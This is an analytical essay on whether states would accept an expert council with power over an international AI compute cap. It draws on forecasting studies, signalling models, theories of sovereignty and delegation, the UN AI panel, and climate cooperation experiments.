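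In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the study's abstract. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together, but the best one they found would have narrowed the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

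The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This category is broader than existential catastrophe. They disagreed mainly about how soon such outcomes might come. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal version of the study, likewise presents it as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

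In 2025 the Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but AI did so in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of risk. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they expected, so a government can't choose between the groups on their records alone.

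Appointing both groups would not settle the matter either, because someone must decide how to combine their answers. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which means multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root. This gives 1.7%. With a threshold of 2%, the council would keep the cap under the first method and lift it under the second.

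### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Even a government that knows exactly which way its advisers lean will not learn everything they know. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using a model in which an adviser learns a fact and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. The adviser faces no direct penalty for any message, and nobody can check whether it is true.

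Let x be how dangerous AI is, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The government chooses how strict its limits are on the same scale, and wants strictness equal to x. The council is more cautious and wants x + b, where both sides know the bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the government's choice and that side's ideal.

Suppose b is 0.1 and the government takes every report literally. A council that finds a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the strictness it wants. If the government learned to subtract 0.1, the council would report 0.7, and so on. The government therefore can't rely on exact figures, but it can rely on vaguer messages. Suppose the council says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the government responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is 0.3, the council's ideal is 0.4, which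 is equally far from both responses. Below that point the council prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie.

To keep the council honest at every boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, the council can credibly send N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

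| Bias (b) | Most messages | Ranges end at | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64, 1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The last column compares the government's average squared error with and without the council's advice. At b = 0.1, the council can say only "low" or "high", but this removes most of the error. At b = 0.3, its advice is useless, even though it knows the exact danger and would partly agree with the government about what to do.

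A cautious council's reassurances are more precise than its warnings, because the ranges it reports for low risk are narrower. When a state that builds AI reports to the council and wants looser limits, its warnings are the more precise, so the council should pay close attention if that state says its own models are dangerous.

The model leaves out several things that make real advice more reliable. Scientists can publish their data, and a body that reports every year has a reputation to protect. A government can also hear more than one adviser. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan find that consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if both lean the same way. A council with both concerned and sceptical members could therefore be more useful than a uniform one, if governments hear from each side.

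Songying Fang and Randall Stone apply similar reasoning to international bodies in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* (2012). In their model, a government facing a crisis must choose whether to leave the decision to a domestic expert. Both the expert and an international organisation know more about the crisis than the government does. The organisation can persuade the government only if its preferences differ from the expert's and are more moderate. This is surprising because one would expect an organisation to need domestic allies who share its preferences.

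If Fang and Stone are right, a council on AI would have most influence where a country's own specialists take a more extreme view than the council, for example by demanding a permanent ban or no limits. A council stricter than a government's own safety agency would struggle to persuade that government. The model is of little use for countries that lack a well-informed domestic expert to compare with the council.

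### Is the UN Panel independent?

States argued about bias when they designed the UN's scientific panel on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. He says wealthy countries opposed any channel for government influence.

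Both camps wanted to protect the Panel from the technology industry, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. CADE describes the members as independent of governments, companies and institutions, which is true of their formal role, but these four still depend on employers with an interest in the findings.

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden accept the members' integrity and say they have no evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders cannot check. The preliminary report names the Panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests, although candidates had to disclose conflicts to the UN. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

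The critics also question how the Panel chose its subjects. The report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and has much less on the harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The Panel may have judged these risks the most important, but it did not explain its ranking. One critic, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so her criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the project.

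The main reason to think the Panel is independent is its distance from governments. States do not approve its findings, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. No country can have more than two members, so no government can fill the Panel with its own nationals. Members also disagree in public about how alarmed to be, as Barral and Bengio have done, and by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning this mix of opinions is an advantage.

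But the Panel gives up much of that advantage when it publishes only what its members can agree on. Tucker and colleagues want it to present competing views with the evidence for each, and to say how confident it is in them. This seems more valuable than their proposal to publish members' interests. Disclosure would be useful, but in Crawford and Sobel's model information is lost even though everyone knows the adviser's bias. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure isn't enough, and also ask for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

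The secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and preferred to draw on a group of UN agencies. States also failed to agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules of procedure. They could still decide to publish minority opinions in the first full report in 2027.

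## What sovereignty means when experts judge the risk

A government can ignore an advisory panel it distrusts, but not a council that must approve any increase in a cap. Finke's third premise is that states would see possible disagreement with such a council as a limit on their sovereignty. He uses a reference work's definition of sovereignty as "complete autonomy and self-determination" in a state's internal and external affairs. Every treaty limits sovereignty in this sense, with or without a council, so the premise needs a narrower definition before anyone can test it.

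### Legal right, policy freedom and control

The political scientist Stephen Krasner showed in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that people use "sovereignty" to mean several things, three of which matter for a treaty on AI. Legal sovereignty is a state's right to enter into binding agreements or refuse them. Policy freedom, which Krasner calls Westphalian sovereignty, means that no outside authority takes part in a government's decisions about its territory. Control is a state's practical ability to determine what happens on its territory and what crosses its borders.

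A state can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. Somalia kept its UN seat in the 1990s while it had no functioning government. Taiwan governs itself and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few states recognise it, so it probably couldn't sign a UN treaty on the use of those chips.

A council on AI could leave one state with less freedom to set its own policy and another with less control over the dangers it faces, and both might complain about their sovereignty. In the earlier calculation, the council kept the cap if the probability of catastrophe was above 2%, while the leading builder's threshold was 25% and the buyer's was 0.5%. If the probability is 5%, the council keeps the cap, and the builder has to forbid training runs it would like to allow. If the probability is 1%, the council lifts the cap. The buyer doesn't have to change its own policy and can still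 ban large training runs at home, but they will now take place abroad and expose its people to a danger it wanted to avoid.

### What states give up when they delegate

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal applied the term "sovereignty costs" to a wide range of losses. The smallest is getting a different outcome on one issue than the state would have chosen. A larger one is losing authority over a whole subject, and the largest come from what they call "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty". *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008) objects that including the smallest losses makes the term too broad, since any treaty that changed a state's behaviour would then have a sovereignty cost. Hathaway counts only losses of autonomy, and thinks an agreement probably has little or no sovereignty cost if it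 gives no authority to an international body.

A government that has promised never to allow AI training above a fixed compute limit has given up more freedom than one that has agreed to receive a panel's annual report, although only the second has delegated anything. This makes it hard to accept delegation as the measure of lost sovereignty in the case of a compute cap.

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. The body's decisions need not be binding, so the definition covers the UN Panel. How much states delegate depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on its independence. A body is more independent if its mandate is vague, it has little oversight, it has its own money, it can act without every state's consent, and states would find it hard to leave.

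The UN Panel is independent in only some of these respects. States do not review its findings, but they appoint its members and set its mandate, and it relies on a few donors. Its reports have no legal effect. The decisions of Finke's council would have far more, and the parties could try to offset that power by giving the council short terms and a tight budget, but a council that feared for its budget would be a poor check on the states that funded it.

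How much sovereignty a state loses also depends on what it would have done otherwise. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which may accept the same nuclear restrictions on paper. The restrictions barely constrain the Dominican Republic, which has neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. A compute cap would similarly constrain the United States far more than Barbados. States also lose the most sovereignty when they delegate security matters, and governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

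*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. States delegated more often when they faced uncertainty and when the parties were numerous or very different, as they would be in a treaty between China and the members of NATO. But a council on AI would have to judge a danger for which hardly any agreed rules exist, whereas a court that settles a dispute can usually apply rules the states have written.

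### Four powers an expert body might have

The table ranks the powers that states could give an expert body, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Power | Example | What a government that disagrees must do | Effect on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | UN Panel on AI | Nothing | Public pressure only |
| Recommend | The tuna commission's scientists | Nothing, but it has to reject specific advice | Stronger pressure on policy |
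| Trigger a duty to respond | International Labour Organization | Put the proposal before its own authorities | Less freedom to set its agenda |
| Decide | Finke's council | Comply, leave the treaty or break it | Less freedom to choose its policy |

None of these powers takes away legal sovereignty, because a state can decline to join. How they affect a state's control depends on whether the experts' judgment reduces a danger the state could not deal with alone.

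Even a body that can only comment may embarrass a government. Bradley and Kelley give the example of the UN Committee against Torture, which called on the United States in 2006 to close its detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The comment attracted a lot of attention, although it was not binding and the United States did not close the facility. If the UN Panel reported that the best method for controlling AI agents had failed, a minister would find it harder to defend a larger training run to parliament.

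A recommendation can also gain legal weight from another treaty. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's food standards are voluntary, but under the WTO's food agreement, a country that wants stricter rules must support them with scientific evidence, which the Europeans failed to do in the hormone dispute. A trade agreement could do the same for AI if it treated systems that met an expert body's recommendations as safe. A country that wanted to keep such a system out would then need evidence to justify excluding it.

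A government that must respond to expert advice still makes the final decision. Members of the International Labour Organization must submit its new conventions to their national authorities, who may reject them. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on disease outbreaks, require a country that restricts travel well beyond the World Health Organization's advice to report its reasons within 48 hours. The main burdens are the time officials spend and the embarrassment of a weak explanation.

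The law of the sea has an arrangement between a duty to respond and a power to decide. Twenty-one specialists in geology, geophysics and hydrography sit on the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which recommends where a coastal state's rights to the distant seabed should end. If the state sets its limits on the basis of the recommendation, they become final and binding, but if it disagrees, it can make a new submission. The scientists' judgment therefore has legal force only when the state accepts it. The United States, which never joined the law of the sea convention, announced its own limits in December 2023 without the commission's review.

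### Consenting to decisions nobody can foresee

In March 1921 German officials refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia required the refusal. But the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all countries with which it was at peace. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. The court accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may exercise its sovereign rights, but would not call this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty."

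On this reasoning, a party to an AI treaty exercises its sovereignty when it accepts the council's authority. Hathaway makes a similar argument about delegation in general. States agree to delegate authority and can nearly always take it back, so she thinks delegation doesn't put them under outside control in any meaningful sense.

One objection is that states joining a council on AI could not know what it would decide in ten years, whereas Germany could read in 1919 what it would have to do about the canal. Hathaway calls unintended consequences perhaps the most important source of tension between delegation and sovereignty. One of her examples is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law. According to the scholars she cites, the founding treaty did not provide for this and member governments had opposed it. Another is the Montreal Protocol on the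 ozone layer, under which a two-thirds vote can tighten controls even for the states that voted against. But she points out that governments know they are handing over decisions they can't predict, and often delegate for that reason.

The reply applies better to Finke's council if the council can only approve or refuse an increase in the cap. The strictest limit it can impose is then the one already in the treaty, so each party knows that limit when it signs. The party does not know how long the cap will last or how much benefit it will give up. A cap that blocks little of value today could block a great deal if more powerful AI could cure common diseases. If the council could also lower the cap, it could make a government stop training that was legal when the government signed, and the objection that nobody consented to the particular decision would be much stronger.

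The government that consented may also have lost power by the time the council meets. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate can approve a treaty without the House of Representatives, and the treaty then binds later presidents who would never have signed it. They can usually withdraw. The United States, for example, left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it, and then gave notice that it would leave again. But withdrawing from an AI treaty might cause the whole agreement to collapse, so a new president who objected only to the council could not escape it without taking that risk.

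States do not always consent freely, either. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion, which makes the *Wimbledon* case an awkward example of a state exercising its sovereignty. Hathaway notes that weaker states now join some agreements mainly because staying out would be worse. Finke expects the parties to press the remaining states to sign. A small country that joined under such pressure might resent the council's authority even if it agreed with most of the council's verdicts.

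### The American objection to the UN Panel

The UN Panel has only the weakest of the four powers, but the United States still objected to it on grounds of sovereignty. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. (The other 72 of the UN's 193 members are not in the count.)

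The American representative strongly objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Lauren Lovelace of the US Mission: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. She also complained that the Panel's members had not been selected transparently. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

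This supports Finke's third premise in one respect, because it shows that a government can see even a panel without powers as a threat to its sovereignty. But the United States gave different reasons from Finke's, and did not mention job loss or how much risk is acceptable. Its fear of authoritarian influence would remain even if the experts weighed every harm as it does. The word "stifle" comes closest to Finke's reasons, because it suggests that the Americans expected the Panel to be too cautious.

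The timing also suggests that the Panel's powers were not the main problem. When the Assembly approved them in August 2025, nobody called for a vote. The United States could have done so, as it did that same day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that resolution, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. By February the Panel had members but no new powers, while the United States had taken a harder line in public. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

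Trump has since shown some concern about the technology while remaining hostile to international regulation. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, an annual meeting of Pacific economies, he said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. His understanding with President Xi that humans must take part in military decisions was a commitment to another state, but it gave no authority to anyone else, so it involved no delegation in Bradley and Kelley's terms. Washington may therefore object more to outside authority than to limits, and might accept a fixed cap more readily than a council that could refuse to raise it. But the evidence for this is thin, because the understanding with Xi does not restrict what American companies may train.

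Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the Panel but objected to a Russian member, whom it linked to a leading state-owned bank.

### China and the developing countries

China voted for the Panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) had called on those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Sovereignty in this sense is mainly protection against foreign technology and interference, and a panel of scientists hardly threatens it. China's vote is weak evidence that it would accept a council with the power to decide. In 2016 China declared an arbitral tribunal's ruling against it over the South China Sea null and void, although it had ratified the convention under which the tribunal ruled.

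The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, used sovereignty as an argument for international AI governance. In August 2025 Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency and urged all delegations to support the new Panel. The following February Uruguay, also speaking for the group, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

This makes sense for a country that relies on foreign companies to tell it how dangerous their models are. If an independent panel gives it better information, it can choose its policy more freely. Guterres similarly said that the Panel would help all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. The same countries might not welcome a council that could overrule them. In the negotiations Oweke described, they wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel.

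### The same dispute in health

At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the *WHO Pandemic Agreement*. During the negotiations, politicians and campaigners in several countries claimed that the agreement would let the WHO impose lockdowns. The final text therefore explicitly rules out any authority for the WHO's secretariat to direct or change a party's national laws or policies, or to require specific actions such as travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns. The WHO's experts can still provide information and make recommendations. A similar clause in an AI treaty would allow an advisory panel but not Finke's council.

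The clause did not persuade the United States, which had left the negotiations in January 2025 when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. In July 2025 the US government also rejected the Assembly's 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the WHO's director-general can declare after consulting a committee of experts. Although a declaration leads only to recommendations, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the amendments would give the WHO undue influence over American health policy.

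The United States had a better legal reason to object to the WHO amendments than to the UN Panel. The amendments would have bound it automatically if it had not rejected them by a deadline, even though it was leaving the WHO. But the same administration made both objections, so they are not independent evidence of how governments in general see expert bodies. Most states let the amendments take effect.

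### Losing control without a treaty

A government that refuses to defer to experts stays free to set its own policy, but it may lose more control to AI than it would have lost to the experts. If an AI system escaped human control in one country, borders would probably not contain it. Spain's representative told the Assembly in February that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres said at the Bridgetown summit that power used to shift among countries but was now moving from states to a few companies and individuals. He was asking for a UN-backed framework, so he had a reason to put it dramatically.

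Suppose a government gives up one unit of policy freedom by deferring to the council, and that deferring would prevent a loss of control with probability p. Deferring is then worthwhile if the government values its control at more than 1/p units. If p is 5%, control has to be worth more than 20 units, which seems easy to accept. If p is 0.1%, it has to be worth more than 1,000. The argument will therefore persuade governments that already think the danger is fairly high, as Finke assumes his signatories do, but it can't settle a dispute with a government that thinks the experts exaggerate.

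Most of the benefit would also come from the cap. The parties could keep a cap and vote on increases without a council. A council adds to their control only if it judges the danger better than they would or makes the cap more credible. Bradley and Kelley count credibility among the main benefits of delegation. If everyone expected the leading builder to give in to its companies and press for an early increase, the other parties would have less reason to keep to the agreement.

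Neither a cap nor a council would solve the separate problem of dependence on foreign companies. A ministry that relies on an American model could still lose access overnight, as users did when the US government restricted Anthropic's model in 2026. President Macron of France suggested another remedy in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before selling in a country's market. France can hope to enforce such a condition through the European Union. But Barbados, which co-hosted the summit, has fewer than 300,000 people, and few AI companies would change a model to keep them as customers.

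## Whether expected disagreement makes states less willing to sign

A government may accept that a council would reduce its sovereignty, in any of the senses above, and still join because it gets more in return. Finke's fourth premise is that expected disagreement makes states less likely to enter the agreement. Read literally, this is almost certainly true, since the prospect of decisions a government dislikes makes joining less attractive. Whether it would keep many governments out depends on how much they expect to lose and what they would get in return.

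### The condition for signing

A state should sign if membership, including all the decisions it will dislike, is worth more on average than staying out. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to a state, staying out is worth nothing, and a council decision at distance d from the state's preference reduces the value of membership by d². One decision at a distance of 5 then reduces that value as much as 25 decisions at a distance of 1.

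If d is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average loss is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. Membership is then worth 10 − 13 = −3, so the state refuses to sign.

The average distance in this example is 3. If d were always 3, the loss would be 9 and the state would sign. The state would therefore accept steady, moderate disagreement, but it refuses to sign because it can't rule out one very unwelcome decision. It would also sign if the chance of the larger distance were below 37.5%. Finke expects governments to change their assessments of AI faster than their views in other policy areas, which makes a large distance hard to rule out in a treaty that lasts for years.

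The value of staying out matters as much as the value of joining, so a state may sign or refuse at the same level of expected disagreement with the council. If the other states would keep a cap anyway, an outsider gets some of the safety without giving anything up. If that is worth 4, the state refuses even when d is always 3, because membership is then worth only 1. If the members instead impose trade penalties that leave outsiders with −5, the state signs in the original example, because joining is worth −3.

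### The price of a right to leave

If the state can leave and lose only 2, it stays when d is 1 and gains 9. When d is 5, it leaves, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission, and loses 2 instead of 15. The expected value of membership is then (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, so the state signs.

The first state's ability to leave harms the other members. Suppose a second state always agrees with the council and gains 10 as long as the first state stays. If the first state leaves, the second loses 12, because it has held back its own companies while a rival resumes training. If the first state is equally likely to stay or leave, the treaty is worth (10 − 12)/2 = −1 to the second state, so the second state refuses to sign.

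A higher exit fee could satisfy both states if the money goes to the members that remain. With a fee of 8, the treaty is worth 0.5 to the first state and (10 − 12 + 8)/2 = 3 to the second. A higher fee also discourages departures over smaller disputes. The first state would leave at any distance above about 3.5 if the fee were 2, but only above about 4.2 if it were 8. The fee would be hard to collect from a government that had just left, so the parties would probably have to pay deposits when they joined.

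### Why a state might want a council that disagrees with it

In the example, the benefit of cooperation is fixed at 10, but a council may increase it by making the cap more credible. If the benefit rises to 15, membership is worth 2 and the state signs, even though it expects the same disagreements. The parties would also have to compare the council with other ways of deciding. If they voted on the cap themselves, a rival's vote might be further from what a state wants than the scientists' verdict would be.

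Kenneth Rogoff made a stronger version of this argument about central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Governments are tempted to let inflation rise to create jobs. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without the jobs. Rogoff showed that society is better off with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A government that expects to be tempted to lift a cap before an election might likewise prefer a council more cautious than itself. But in Rogoff's model the banker can be too strict, because someone who cares only about inflation responds too little to economic shocks.

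Governments also delegate to bind their successors. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik found that in the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, the firmest support for binding enforcement came from new democracies such as Italy, whose governments feared a return to dictatorship. Britain and other long-established democracies opposed it. If governments had mainly worried about losing sovereignty, the new democracies should have been equally reluctant, since they had as much to lose.

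A government that favours a cap and expects to lose the next election is in a similar position. However, the treaty binds its successor only if leaving is difficult, and an easy exit persuaded the hesitant state to sign. In the United States, the opposition can also see what the government is trying to do and could block the treaty in the Senate.

Uncertainty about who will gain can also help states reach agreement. Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that parties who cannot tell how rules will affect them have a reason to choose ones acceptable from any position. Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (1998) supports this with a model of three countries. The countries form a larger coalition when they negotiate before learning who benefits most from cutting pollution than when they negotiate afterwards.

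For instance, suppose a cap will turn out to be worth 6 to two states and −6 to a third. Before anyone knows which state will lose, the cap is worth 2 to each on average, so all three sign. Once they know, the one that stands to lose refuses to sign.

This differs from the first example, where uncertainty led the state to refuse because a wider range of possible distances raised the average loss from membership. Here, the average loss stays the same and uncertainty only hides who will lose. A treaty on AI would involve both kinds of uncertainty.

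The states that matter most for a cap already know a good deal about their positions. Finke assumes American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Washington can guess that it would lose more than most from a cap. But nobody knows who will lead in ten years or whose workers AI will replace first. The parties might therefore find it easier to sign before the council forecasts each country's gains and losses, which means better advice could make agreement harder.

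A shared assessment can also bring the parties closer to the council. European governments once disputed how much of their acid rain came from abroad. They set up common monitoring under a 1979 convention, and used a common computer model of where the pollution landed when they negotiated a 1994 protocol to cut sulphur emissions. If the council's reports reduced the larger distance in the example from 5 to 4, the average cost would fall to 8.5, and the state would sign even without a right to leave.

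Scientists can measure sulphur in rain, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. The forecasters who spent weeks discussing that risk in 2023 barely changed their estimates, so governments seem unlikely to converge much either.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the danger point

Laboratory experiments on climate agreements provide the best evidence that scientific uncertainty can prevent cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 German students play for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither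 was binding.

| Chips needed | Loss in a catastrophe | Groups that avoided it | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, but not when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the group needs 150 chips to avoid catastrophe and the other nine players buy 15 each. The tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid a loss of €15, so it pays to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip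 is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player would prefer that someone else buy it.

In a theoretical paper on climate treaties, Barrett describes the first situation as one in which nature enforces the agreement, because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made the players' promises less reliable. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, the players proposed higher targets on average, but 82% contributed less than they had pledged. A government's signature on an ambitious declaration may be similarly weak evidence of what it will do.

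Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how precise the science has to be. If everyone else contributes their share of the total needed for complete safety, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have earned if contributed. If the possible thresholds span R chips, holding back raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, at an average cost of €15/R. The player therefore gains on average by holding back when R is above 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

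The players behaved roughly as this predicts. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 80% to 55%.

These games had a single round, whereas governments can watch one another for years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round experiment with 240 participants, in which some groups received a better estimate of the threshold halfway through. An estimate within 10% of the expected threshold increased cooperation, though not reliably, and one within 30% did not.

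Even perfect knowledge may not be enough when cooperation requires a large sacrifice. Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a larger online experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When groups had to give up about half their money, all of them reached a known threshold, and 80% reached the midpoint of an uncertain one. When they had to give up three quarters, the figures were 64% and 28%. The 80% figure is also evidence that uncertainty does not always prevent cooperation.

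This evidence suggests that a council on AI would help cooperation more by identifying where the danger begins than by estimating how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose it can say only that loss of control becomes likely somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest training run. Every party might support a cap in principle and still ask for a slightly higher one each year, since one small increase adds little risk. The parties then could not rely on fear of the disaster to keep them to the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest deliberate enforcement instead, such as the trade restrictions that protected the ozone treaty. Like the trade penalties in the signing example, these restrictions make states worse off if they stay out.

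The experiments support Finke's inference only indirectly. The players all knew the same range of thresholds, so they had no expert to disagree with, and nobody could refuse to join the game. Cooperation collapsed without any disagreement about risk. In real negotiations, a wide range might reduce cooperation further by letting each government believe whichever end suits it.

AI also differs from the game in a way that could make a known threshold more effective. The players' contributions added up, so one player's cheating often made little difference, whereas one developer might lose control of AI on its own. A state that knew exactly where this would happen, and expected to suffer the consequences itself, would have no reason to go that far.

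### Who signed the declarations on AI

Non-binding declarations on AI show which governments were willing to sign a common text. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, Britain and China.

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that 61 countries signed, including China and India. According to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*, the declaration was a non-binding pledge to make AI open, ethical, safe and sustainable. Such a pledge probably could not have let scientists overrule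 a government.

At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive European regulation and warned against cooperating with authoritarian governments, by which he seems to have meant China. Aktuálně.cz reports that he also objected to ideological interference in AI and said that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. The last remark expresses a difference in caution, so it fits Finke's account. The others concern rivalry with China and the American dispute over free speech online.

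Britain gave quite different reasons. The prime minister's office said that Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest. A government spokesperson added that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain did sign a separate statement on cybersecurity at the summit. Since it wanted the declaration to say more about security, it is very unlikely to have refused because it thought the drafters were too cautious.

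Domestic politics is the simplest explanation for the change in Washington. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration wanted fewer rules for AI than its predecessor. A new government can also see the danger differently, so the two explanations overlap. But it would then disagree with the previous administration as much as with any scientist, and a council designed to match American opinion in 2023 would no longer have matched it by 2025.

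The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies agreed to on 9 November 2026, is a better test because it deals with the most dangerous AI systems. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the evaluations will cover cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results and improve warnings about serious incidents. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

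Only six countries signed at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States and China did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. The text remained open to others, which may explain why President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government two weeks later.

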